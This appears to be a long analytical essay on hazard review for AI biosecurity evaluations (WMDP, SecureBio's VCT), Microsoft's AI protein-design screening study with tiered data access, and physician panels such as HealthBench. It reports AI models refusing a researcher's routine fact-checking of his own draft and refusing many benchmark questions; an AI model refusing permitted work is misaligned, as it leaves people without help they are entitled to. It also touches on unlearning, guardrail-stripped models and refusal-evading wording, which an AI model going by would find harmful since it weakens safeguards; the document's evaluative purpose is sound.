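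The developers of the WMDP benchmark don't say whether the reviewers were independent of the project. A consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, consultants and companies developed the benchmark, according to the Center for AI Safety's release page, *The WMDP Benchmark*. A reviewer who had no part in writing a question could therefore still have had a stake in the project.

The cross-check excluded the cybersecurity questions, which made up more than half of the set, because the experts were mostly concerned about biology and chemistry. The legal review did include the cybersecurity questions, but it covered only whether the information was legal to export, and information that is legal to export can still be useful to an attacker.

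Reviewing questions one at a time can also miss a hazard that the questions create together. More than a thousand individually harmless biology questions, sorted by topic and chosen with an attacker's needs in mind, form something like a syllabus. Li and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use" and offer their filter as the remedy. But a reviewer who sees only one question can't judge what the whole set emphasizes. At least one expert should read the complete set before release, just as a board should reread an uplift study after removing material from it.

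The first release of WMDP had 4,157 questions and the revised version has 3,668, so the team removed at least 489. Whatever the reason, anyone who downloaded the first version still has the removed questions.

### Do the proxies track the danger?

The team removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive, about one for every ten it published. It kept them as a private test of whether the public questions were good proxies.

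Li and colleagues ran that test on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, before and after applying their own unlearning method. Its accuracy on the public biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on the 122 private questions was similar to its public score both times, so they concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

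This is modest support, because it comes from one model measured twice. The unlearning method also drew on the research papers the team had used to write the biology questions. If the private questions came from the same papers, the method could have lowered both scores even if the public questions were generally poor proxies. Outsiders can't repeat the test without the private questions, so even the public benchmark depends partly on trust.

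Unlearning also showed that the proxies are close to ordinary science. It lowered Zephyr-7B's score on a standard set of virology questions, unrelated to weapons, from 52.4% to 25.9%.

WMDP has since lost most of its value as a warning. Only a low score is reassuring, and GPT-4 already answered 82.2% of the biology questions correctly in the original paper. By the following spring, OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% on WMDP, compared with 60% for human experts, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). Li and colleagues had suggested that governments could set a threshold score above which a model would need fuller testing, but every leading model would now exceed almost any sensible threshold.

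High scores may also partly reflect memorization. Li and colleagues point out that many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. Since the release, developers may also have trained models on the questions and answers, deliberately or not.

### A test built from failed experiments

SecureBio designed the VCT to measure something closer to laboratory work. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists with an average of almost six years of research experience contributed more than 500 questions based on their own work. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio then removed those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions,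 221 of them with images.

The virologists' review was meant to verify the answers. SecureBio itself judged which material was too hazardous to include. It left out a small portion of virology and restricted access to the rest.

The test is restricted because its advice is hazardous, even though SecureBio writes that every technique in it is a standard method that scientists use daily for beneficial research. Together, the 322 verified answers about why experiments fail form a log of common mistakes and their remedies, the kind of material a publication board would be especially reluctant to release from an uplift study.

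Removing the questions that non-experts could answer by searching made the VCT a better test of tacit knowledge. It also made the test more hazardous, because the remaining answers are more useful to an attacker, who can't look them up either. The usual defense of publication, that the material is already public, is weak for the VCT because its makers removed the questions to which that defense most clearly applied.

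### Who may use the closed test

According to SecureBio's *Virology Capabilities Test*, organizations with a record in biosecurity or AI safety can request the VCT for free, subject to export restrictions. Requests go to SecureBio, so the organization that created the test apparently also decides who sees it. A university virologist who doubts an answer might not have a record in biosecurity or AI safety, even though virologists are best able to find mistakes.

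The main users are AI developers and governments. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, quoted in TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, describes the VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". SecureBio (2026) announced in February a three-year project to develop biological evaluations for the European Commission's AI Office, which includes integrating existing tests like the VCT. SecureBio had already won a contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

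SecureBio therefore has a financial interest in the test's reputation, and it also controls access to the test and runs it on developers' unreleased models. SecureBio says it follows published principles on independence and transparency that build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Those principles are a reason to be more confident in how it runs the test, but they don't let an outsider check a particular answer.

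### What virologists and models scored

Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions that SecureBio had matched to their specialties. In April 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8% on the full test and outscored 94% of the virologists on their matched questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6%. Google had released the first model to beat the median virologist, Gemini 1.5 Pro, in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio reported the results.

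Scores have risen since. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48%, according to TakeoverBench. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of about 54%, nearly two and a half times the virologists' average. OpenAI has since released a newer model.

Refusals complicate the comparison because, if an evaluator counts them as wrong answers, the score understates a capable model's knowledge. In two related tests, on molecular biology and human pathology, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. SecureBio also received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with its guardrails and learned refusals removed, which helps to separate a model's knowledge from its tendency to refuse.

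The virologists' low average may partly reflect how the answer key was made. Each answer is the consensus of a few experts, and SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse at identifying that consensus than it had expected. Some answers might also be wrong, or correct only in certain laboratories. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models' answers consistently differed from the key, and began to consider how to measure progress when expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard.

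Either explanation should worry a publication board that relies on a single virologist, whose view of a technical detail could easily differ from the consensus of several. A group might do better. According to Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, the funder recommended a $37,000 grant in March 2025 to study how experts perform on the VCT when they work together.

The baseline also affects how developers should use the scores. AI Frontiers warns that some companies are setting their thresholds for concern so high that a real virologist would fall below them. For example, a 50% threshold on the VCT would classify the average expert as no cause for concern, even though such an expert has the skill to do serious harm.

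### What outsiders can check

The two benchmarks leave outsiders with different doubts.

| What an outsider might ask | WMDP | VCT |
|---|---|---|
| Are the answers correct? | Anyone can check | Only approved organizations can check |
| Could the answers be in a model's training data? | Yes, because they are online | Less likely, though major developers have access |
| Does it test practical skill? | Mostly factual knowledge | Troubleshooting, but only in writing |
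| Did the reviewers remove the right questions? | Anyone can inspect those that remain, but not the 122 private ones | The public can inspect neither group |

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the biological evaluations of eight AI developers. It found that models quickly reached the top scores on publicly described benchmarks, and that outsiders could not judge the quality of tests that developers did not fully describe.

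For virology, the closed VCT is a better measure than WMDP. Anyone can verify WMDP's answers because the test is open, but its questions cover facts rather than laboratory skill. If a model is good at troubleshooting, a government needs to know, even if the evidence is hard to share. The VCT would deserve more trust, though, if people with no tie to SecureBio could audit it.

An audit could be small. If a tenth of the answers were wrong, an auditor who checked 30 random questions would have about a 96% chance of encountering at least one mistake. Recognizing the mistake would be harder. Virologists score 22% on average, so few could do it alone. The auditor would need a panel, and the panel might have to run the experiment to settle some disputes.

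SecureBio could also borrow WMDP's method and decide question by question what to release. The public has seen an example question, but releasing the 30 least hazardous would show far more about the test's quality. Those 30 would lose their value for testing new models, and the other 292 would stay restricted.

Statistics could help a board choose which test questions to release. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026), Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND used item response theory, which estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. They found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, while a group of harder tasks still distinguishes between models. A question that every model answers correctly is a good candidate for release, because it no longer helps to compare models and people may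 already be able to get the answer from a chatbot. The board would still have to check whether the models' safeguards block such requests.

### From a test score to a real-world risk

Even a perfect answer key would not show how dangerous a model is. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is a review with this limitation as its main theme. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years of experience in and around biodefense, drew on his notes about benchmarks, human trials, DNA-order screening and developers' safety frameworks. Turner examines what AI biosecurity evaluations measure and how far their results are from an estimate of real-world risk.

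WMDP and the VCT leave out much of what an attacker would have to do. WMDP can show that a model has a relevant fact, and the VCT can show that a model can diagnose a failed experiment from a virologist's description. An attacker would also have to notice that something had failed, describe it accurately, get the right materials and carry out the advice by hand. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, caution that high VCT scores don't establish that a model can support an experiment from start to finish. They recommend separate measures of finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. Of these, WMDP mainly covers finding information and the VCT mainly covers troubleshooting.

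Human trials come closer to the real task than benchmarks do. In Active Site's laboratory trial, novices gained no clear advantage from models of the same generation as those outscoring virologists on benchmarks. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* therefore ranks uplift studies on biological tasks above benchmarks as evidence of risk.

The VCT scores are still relevant, because novices are only one group of possible users. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, since they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. The VCT's questions resemble those a trained person would ask, so its scores may better indicate what such a person could gain.

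The gap between benchmark scores and real-world risk also matters when a board decides whether to publish a question. The case for releasing a borderline question depends on how much the public would learn from the test. If scores are only loosely connected to risk, the public learns less, but the answer is just as useful to an attacker. A board should therefore be stricter with a benchmark question than with an overall result from an uplift study, which is better evidence of risk and usually contains less technical detail.

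Turner's experience suggests that boards would find it difficult to save time by having AI models screen the questions first. He gave AI agents his draft and its sources and asked them to check the facts. Because the text discussed subjects such as misuse and screening evasion, nearly every model he tried eventually refused, and he finished the checking himself. A board that wanted automated help with thousands of questions would probably need special access to models with fewer restrictions.

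## Microsoft's protein-design study and its tiered-access data

On 2 October 2025, *Science* published a Microsoft-led study without some of its data and code. Researchers apply for the withheld files through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that agreed to control access indefinitely. The US biosecurity board had no such system for controlled access when it reviewed the bird flu papers in 2012. The 2026 proposal would pair its advisory boards with one.

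A laboratory that has designed a protein on a computer usually buys the DNA that encodes it from a company that makes DNA to order. The company checks the customer and screens the order with software that looks for similarities to known hazards. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues found that this software did not reliably detect AI-designed variants of hazardous proteins, and that a patch improved detection. They assessed the variants only by computer prediction, so the study doesn't show whether any of them would have worked.

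### A warning before publication

Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, found the weakness in autumn 2023 while preparing a case study for a workshop. They first contacted the affected companies. Horvitz names two, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, on Microsoft's research podcast. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the team sent sequences to four companies.

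The researchers also showed a draft to a few trusted contacts in government. A White House biosecurity official advised them not to distribute it, according to The Tech. Horvitz recalls that an official called the weakness the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In computer security, a zero day is a flaw that defenders don't know about and so have had no time to fix.

Wittmann says in the podcast that all the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. These patches only had to handle the example from the workshop. Horvitz wrote in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) that the team then worked in confidence with companies, biosecurity organizations and policymakers for about 10 months to test a wider range of cases and improve the patches.

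Around July 2024, the researchers told the rest of the industry about the weakness and the updated software at the same time, through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has more than 40 member companies and organizations in 10 countries. James Diggans, who chairs the consortium's board, says members were grateful, though he also works for Twist and co-wrote the study. Before then, some companies may have relied for about nine months on software with a weakness known only to a small group.

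### Most of the two years went on deciding what to print

According to Wittmann, the team wrote the paper within a month and expanded it within two. They then spent one and a half to two years working out what it could include.

The study team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organizations and policy experts, who gave contradictory advice. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author and IBBIS's technical lead, recalls that some said researchers should never share such information because the consequences could be catastrophic. Others told the team that nobody could build defences without it.

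The team settled on asking, for each item, whether making it public would change the risk at all, given what someone could already do with freely available tools. This let them publish more than they had first intended. They had posted a cautious preprint in December 2024, and Alexanian says the *Science* version restored a lot of information.

Part of the pressure for detail came from peer reviewers, who asked for some of the most sensitive material even though Horvitz and his colleagues had explained in the manuscript why they left it out. The team responded with a plan for a permanent gatekeeper, refined it with IBBIS, and persuaded the journal to accept it. Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access as a way to manage an information hazard.

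The authors, not an independent board, decided what to withhold after taking advice, and the editors could have refused to publish. IBBIS's technical lead was among the authors, so the organization that controls access to the files also helped decide which ones to restrict. The case is therefore good evidence that a journal will work with an outside custodian, but little evidence of what an independent board would have withheld.

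### What each tier holds

Alexanian describes three levels of restricted material. The team ranked them by how much work each would save somebody who wanted to do harm.

| Restricted material | Work it could save an attacker | Honest use |
|---|---|---|
| The designed protein sequences | Setting up the design tools and running them | Testing new screening software |
| The sequences, with a record of which ones the software flagged | Finding out by trial and error what gets through | Checking the paper's detection results |
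| The software that produced them | Building the whole process | Repeating or extending the study |

The middle level adds only a yes or no to each sequence. Alexanian thinks the sequences alone might help an attacker only a little, but that this addition would make the attacker's life "quite a bit easier". Someone else has already checked the sequences, so the attacker doesn't have to. A corrected transcript from an uplift study is more hazardous than a raw one for the same reason.

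The levels also let IBBIS give people only what they need. Someone testing a screening program may need the sequences but not the code. With a single archive, IBBIS would have had to judge every applicant as though they wanted its most dangerous file.

### How somebody gets access

Applicants give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign a usage agreement that is tailored to the material and includes a promise not to disclose it.

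The team borrowed much of this from the customer checks that DNA companies already make. Most people with a genuine reason should get access, and Alexanian describes the question as not "what gets you in but what gets you out". Applicants need an affiliation with a recognizable institution or a good explanation for not having one. If IBBIS turns someone down, it sends a list of reasons, which the applicant can dispute.

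Suppose a programmer at a small university in Ghana has written a screening tool and wants to test it on the designed sequences. IBBIS would confirm that she works there, and the committee would consider whether the test makes sense. If she also asked for the software that produced the sequences, she would probably have to explain why the sequences alone weren't enough.

Microsoft's two accounts don't name the committee's members or explain who appoints them, how they vote or how long they take. They also don't describe what happens to someone who breaks the agreement, though even if a lawsuit punished a leak, it couldn't retrieve the file.

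The risk of a leak also grows with every approval. If each recipient has a 1 in 200 chance of leaking the material in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak over five years is:

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ = 22% for 10 recipients

1 − 0.995²⁵⁰ = 71% for 50 recipients

Those rates are invented, but the pattern holds for any constant risk. A custodian can keep the total down by approving fewer people, which hurts research, or by letting approved researchers run their analysis on the custodian's computers without taking a copy. The second option would particularly suit a scoring rubric or a set of transcripts from an uplift study, because most readers would want to check something in the file without needing to keep it.

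### Who pays, and when the restrictions end

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment, a fund whose returns are meant to cover storage and reviews permanently. Horvitz modelled it on the endowment behind Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI. He doesn't give the amount. If the programme cost $100,000 a year, for example, and the fund earned 4% after inflation, the endowment would need to be $2.5 million.

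An endowment is a better way to fund the committee than an annual grant, because a sponsor that renews the money every year can cut funding if the committee approves a critic's request for data. Microsoft gave up some of that leverage by paying at the start, though how much depends on the terms of the gift.

The arrangement also allows for declassification once the risk has subsided, and for another trusted organization to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Horvitz doesn't explain who would make either decision or what test they would apply to the files.

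The three levels will probably stay sensitive for different lengths of time. The record of what the software flagged describes specific versions of programs, so it should become less useful to an attacker as companies replace them. The sequences may stay sensitive for longer, since some companies may never install good screening. The code could lose its sensitivity if free tools become so easy to use that withholding it protects nobody. In October 2026, AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* examined a related threat to managed access, that AI agents might reconstruct a withheld tool from limited public information.

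When a committee releases data, it should record whether it did so because nobody can misuse the data any more or because anyone can now produce it themselves. Both reasons justify publication, but the second means defenders still need to address the risk.

### What has happened since

The clearest sign of later use is another Microsoft paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026). Horvitz and his co-workers gave four recently patched tools a harder version of the original problem. Two coped without changes, and the other two improved when upgraded. The paper still stresses the urgent need to develop other approaches to screening. Its data statement describes the supplementary data as an information hazard too, and researchers again have to request them through IBBIS.

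The arrangement has continued beyond the original study, and at least one more journal has accepted it. But a second deposit by the same company is weak evidence of wider demand. Alexanian said in the podcast that IBBIS was already talking to other holders of hazardous data about a similar process.

It is harder to tell how well the system works for applicants without counts of applications, approvals and refusals, along with waiting times. Neither Microsoft's accounts from the launch nor the later paper's data statement provides them. Complaints would help too, but a small number wouldn't prove much, because people discouraged by the form tend not to submit it. IBBIS could publish such figures every year without revealing anything hazardous.

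The speed of access decisions is especially important. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* blames slow and opaque reviews for how little biosecurity research has gone through existing oversight. If access takes six months, a doctoral student will choose another topic.

AI developers have adopted a related idea for their products. OpenAI restricts its GPT-Rosalind model to trusted users, and Anthropic does the same with Claude Science, according to *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it and cut off their access. IBBIS can't do either once it has sent someone a file, so it has to do more of its checking beforehand.

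### The comparison with software flaws

Horvitz and his colleagues took their method from coordinated disclosure, the usual way of handling software security flaws. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the product. The company acknowledges the report, writes a patch and lets the finder check it. It then releases the patch and a public advisory together and credits the finder. SecureWorld's *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure* summarizes this advice from CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts.

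The finder and the company usually agree on a date for going public. CERT/CC, a long-established centre that coordinates such reports, gives 45 to 90 days as the normal range in *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* and recommends treating any deadline as a starting point for negotiation.

| Stage | Typical software flaw | Microsoft's study |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | To the company that makes the product | To DNA companies and White House officials |
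| Repair | One company patches its own product | First fix in one or two weeks; broader patches after about 10 months |
| First public account | 45 to 90 days after the report | About 14 months after the discovery, as a preprint |
| Full account | Often with the patch or soon after | After two years, with three levels of material still restricted |

In computer security, the deadline gives the company time to protect its customers. It also keeps the company from delaying a fix, because the flaw will become public whether or not a patch is ready. Both benefits depend on somebody being able to write a patch.

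Coordinated vulnerability disclosure only partly suits DNA screening. In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi point out that weaknesses in screening tools often affect several tools at once. These weaknesses often come from new biological knowledge or from the public databases the tools use. Someone who finds one may therefore have to warn a whole industry in confidence, and each additional person warned could leak the information. The three write for a consortium of biosecurity organizations that has already drawn up data-sharing agreements for this purpose and is trying to set up a permanent working group that future finders could contact.

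The patched software still missed a small fraction of the variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Wittmann expects a harder problem later, when AI tools can design proteins that don't resemble any known hazard. Screeners would then have to predict what an unfamiliar protein does, which an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre also called a significant future challenge. Horvitz's team had to plan for details that might stay dangerous after everyone had updated, whereas a software company can usually publish the details of a flaw once customers have installed the patch.

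Some hazards from uplift studies can't be patched. If volunteers find wording that gets past a chatbot's refusals, the developer can fix the weakness, and a 90-day publication deadline would be reasonable. This works only while the developer controls the model, because people who have downloaded an open model can keep the unpatched version indefinitely. A log of the mistakes that novices make at the bench is worse, because no company can change the underlying biology. Publishing the log by a deadline would only delay the harm, so a board should instead set a date to reconsider its decision.

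Computer security has these disputes too. Alexanian notes that researchers at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, complain about how companies treated them when they tried to report flaws in pacemakers responsibly.

### Objections to a permanent gatekeeper

David Baker and George Church, prominent protein and genome scientists, had warned against this kind of restriction while the Microsoft team was still working in secret. In *Protein design meets biosecurity* (2024), they asked funders, publishers and policymakers to discourage "the use of biosecurity as an excuse to not share new methods". They preferred that companies screen and log every sequence they make. Baker almost certainly knew about the problem, since he organized the 2023 workshop with Horvitz and others, and The Tech reports that he worked on the original case study.

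Their objection applies better to the restricted software, which is a method, than to the record of what got past the screening, which is closer to a list of weaknesses someone could exploit. The team can also reply that it published the finding and most of the argument, and that people with a legitimate reason can get the rest. Whether they can depends on how IBBIS treats applicants in practice. Refused applicants currently appeal to IBBIS itself, and an outside reviewer would make the promise of access more credible.

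Access requirements can also keep researchers out even when no one's request is refused. Michelman (2026), in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research*, reported on a neuroscientist at the University of Louisville who went to download data from a large study of child development and found that new security requirements covered its genomic information. Those rules have a different purpose, protecting participants' privacy, but place a similar burden on researchers. Unlike a large company, a small laboratory may have no lawyers to read a non-disclosure agreement and no staff to secure a server.

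One complaint about tiered access is that it disadvantages researchers in poorer countries. The test of a "recognizable" institution favours universities that reviewers in Europe and North America have heard of, though IBBIS helps by letting applicants explain an unusual affiliation. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) tries to reconcile security with fair access for AI tools, where the same problem arises. US export rules could be a further barrier. They complicated the sharing of the bird flu papers, and neither of Microsoft's accounts explains whether they apply to the restricted files.

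Unequal access would weaken security as well as fairness. Someone trying to buy dangerous DNA has reason to look for the company with the worst screening, in any country. If programmers in countries with young biotechnology industries can't test their screening tools against the restricted sequences, companies there may end up with the weakest screening. IBBIS could reduce this problem by testing the programmers' software in-house and returning only a score, which would require far less trust than sending them the sequences.

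The arrangement also depends heavily on one young organization, IBBIS. NTI's *New International Biosecurity Organization Launched to Safeguard Bioscience* describes it as independent and headquartered in Geneva. IBBIS helped design the access system, one of its staff co-wrote the study, and it now reviews the requests. It also hosts the consortium that defines which DNA sequences companies should worry about, whose members include Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi. A scientist who disagreed with IBBIS about what counts as dangerous could face the same people at each of these stages.

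The endowment protects the data programme, but other work at IBBIS has less secure funding. SBRC's *Defining dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium* asks donors for between $162,500 and $539,800 to run the consortium for one more year. If projects like this closed, IBBIS might find it harder to keep the expertise it needs to judge requests, even with money set aside for the reviews.

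The plan for a successor partly addresses this worry. Horvitz and his colleagues could address more of it by naming the successor now and giving it an encrypted copy of the files and a vote on difficult requests. The successor would then know the material before it had to take over, and refused applicants could turn to it, but a second copy would also increase the risk of a leak.

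## Physician panels in health AI evaluations

The proposal that Paskov and colleagues reported also covers medical studies. Doctors are far easier to find than specialists in biological weapons, and OpenAI alone works with hundreds of doctors. The largest physician panels judge whether a chatbot's answers are good and safe for patients. They don't decide what a research paper may disclose, so they are better evidence of how often doctors agree than of how a publication board would work.

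### How 262 physicians wrote HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, in May 2025. AI models generated some of the conversations, and people trying to make a chatbot fail produced others, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The 262 physicians who worked on the benchmark had practised in 60 countries. They wrote 48,562 criteria for grading replies, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with its own Chinese-language benchmark.

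Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, positive for something a good reply should contain and negative for something it should avoid. An AI model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria a reply meets. The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available.

Suppose somebody asks about a sprained ankle, and the doctors write three positive criteria worth 8, 7 and 5 points and one penalty of −8 for unsafe advice. A reply that meets all three positive criteria but includes unsafe advice scores (20 − 8) / 20, or 60%, while a safe reply that meets only the first criterion scores 8 / 20, or 40%. Ranking the unsafe reply higher may be tolerable in a measure of overall quality, but a board reviewing a draft needs a rule that one dangerous line is enough to hold back the passage, however useful the rest is.

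OpenAI also made a subset based on physician consensus, using 34 criteria for especially important behaviours. A criterion counts for a conversation only if most of the several physicians who considered it agreed that it belonged there. The subset contains the 3,671 conversations with at least one positive criterion of this kind, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). The consensus is about which criteria apply, and doctors who agree on a criterion can still disagree about whether a reply meets it.

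### How often the doctors agreed

The HealthBench physicians disagreed fairly often. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 of the physicians, covering 29,511 cases. A case is one criterion applied to one reply, and nearly all had exactly two graders. The graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases. HealthBench's own evaluation calculated agreement differently and reported a range of 55% to 75%.

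The doctors were unanimous in 77.5% of cases, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²).

The split rate also gives a rough idea of how often a single doctor is wrong. If every case has a right answer and each doctor independently errs with probability e, two doctors disagree with probability:

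2e(1 − e) = 0.225, so e ≈ 13%

A majority vote among five such doctors would be wrong about 1.8% of the time, twice the rate for a panel whose members each err 10% of the time. The true figure could be higher, because two doctors who make the same mistake appear to agree, or lower, because some disagreements are reasonable differences of opinion.

Replacing the strictest and most lenient doctors would hardly reduce disagreement, because differences between individual doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no sign that doctors disagreed less often on cases in their own specialty, but this was a weak test because they had to infer each doctor's specialty from the cases that doctor graded.

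Doctors split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. A hazard board might therefore gain more from requiring the complete protocol and rubric before it votes than from adding members, though missing or ambiguous context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

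No doctor graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how many of the disagreements reflect individual doctors' inconsistency from day to day. A hazard board could measure its own reviewers' consistency with little extra work by mixing a few old items into a new batch some months later.

### Newer panels

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that a panel of more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. Some wrote ideal replies and others rated the models' replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies about severe mental illness, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o.

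These clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. By the same rough formula, each would be wrong in about 13% to 18% of cases, and a majority of five would be wrong in about 2% to 4%. A board that judged self-harm material no more reliably would release several dangerous passages in every hundred it reviewed.

OpenAI internally uses the evaluations it built with the clinicians. It chose difficult conversations that were likely to draw a bad reply, so publishing the whole set could give readers wording that had drawn bad replies from a model. OpenAI doesn't give this as its reason for keeping the evaluations private, and it may just want to keep test material out of its models' training data.

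The panels of 2026 are larger or more elaborate, but their task is much the same. In April OpenAI released HealthBench Professional. Physicians wrote its conversations and criteria, and other physicians settled disputes in several stages, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, physician advisers tried 6,924 conversations in their daily work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to TechTarget. A hazard board would most want to read the other 0.4%, about 28 responses.

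In June, OpenAI described a comparison in which some physicians wrote replies without AI and a separate panel judged them against the models' replies. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians across 3,500 reviewed responses. Separating the writers from the judges is a good precaution that would also suit a publication board. But OpenAI ran and reported this test of its own product, and neither of its two accounts describes clinicians deciding what to publish.

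Doctors can also agree and be wrong. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate medical AI, compared HealthBench Professional's criteria with clinical guidelines. Of the 985 clinical criteria, 89% had support in a guideline and 28, or about 3%, contradicted one. The figures are approximate because an AI model did much of the checking, with people verifying its work. The check was possible because medicine has written guidelines. A hazard board has no comparable standard for judging how much a transcript would help somebody do harm, so its shared mistakes are harder to catch.

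### The Oxford trial published nearly everything

HealthBench grades replies, whereas an uplift study has to test people. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) is a large medical example. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name the possible conditions and choose among five actions, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

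The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever resources they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website. The researchers collected 600 responses from each of the four groups.

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, so the uplift ratio for naming conditions was below 1.

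The transcripts help explain why. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's opening message left out important information. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, participants often left it out of their final answer.

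Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* reports that physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 13% on the benchmark, while those with models from April 2025 scored 48%. The models alone scored 49%, so the physicians added no measurable improvement. The low score without AI may be partly due to the grading, since 39% of the criteria reward completeness and busy physicians tend to write short replies.

Bean and colleagues registered their plan in advance and shared their data, including the conversations, along with the analysis code, the full scenarios and the lists of correct conditions. Releasing the answer key and transcripts was harmless because the scenarios covered common conditions such as gallstones and hay fever, and knowing the right answers only helps readers look after themselves. An Oxford ethics committee approved the study. The paper describes no separate review of what publication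 might reveal, but such a review seems unlikely to have found a hazard.

Because the files are public, a sceptic can check the team's reading of the conversations without asking permission, which was not possible for Active Site's laboratory trial. A board that sent every medical study through a hazard review would risk this advantage for very little gain in safety.

Seven doctors worked on the trial's content. Three drafted the scenarios and revised them until all three agreed on the right action. Four others, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider. A publication board can't change a study's results to reach agreement, as the first group revised its scenarios, but it can rewrite a worrying passage in a draft until every member accepts it.

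### Where medical studies do carry hazards

A medical study becomes hazardous when the knowledge needed to treat an injury could also help someone cause it. This applies mainly to studies of overdose, poisoning, self-harm and drug misuse.

Suppose a university tests whether a chatbot helps people respond when a relative may have swallowed too much of a medicine. The study has a good purpose, but its scoring rubric might list the amounts at which different medicines become dangerous, and its record of participants' errors might show which mistakes delay treatment. Some transcripts might contain harmful instructions that a participant got from the model by accident. The researchers could publish the success rates, the advice to call for help and the proportion of replies with a dangerous mistake, and share the rubric and the worst transcripts only with poison specialists.

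AI developers already make a similar compromise in their products. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a training method called safe completions, under which a model may give "a partial or high-level answer" when the full detail could be unsafe. A paper can likewise report that a model gave dangerous advice in 4 of 200 conversations without printing the advice.

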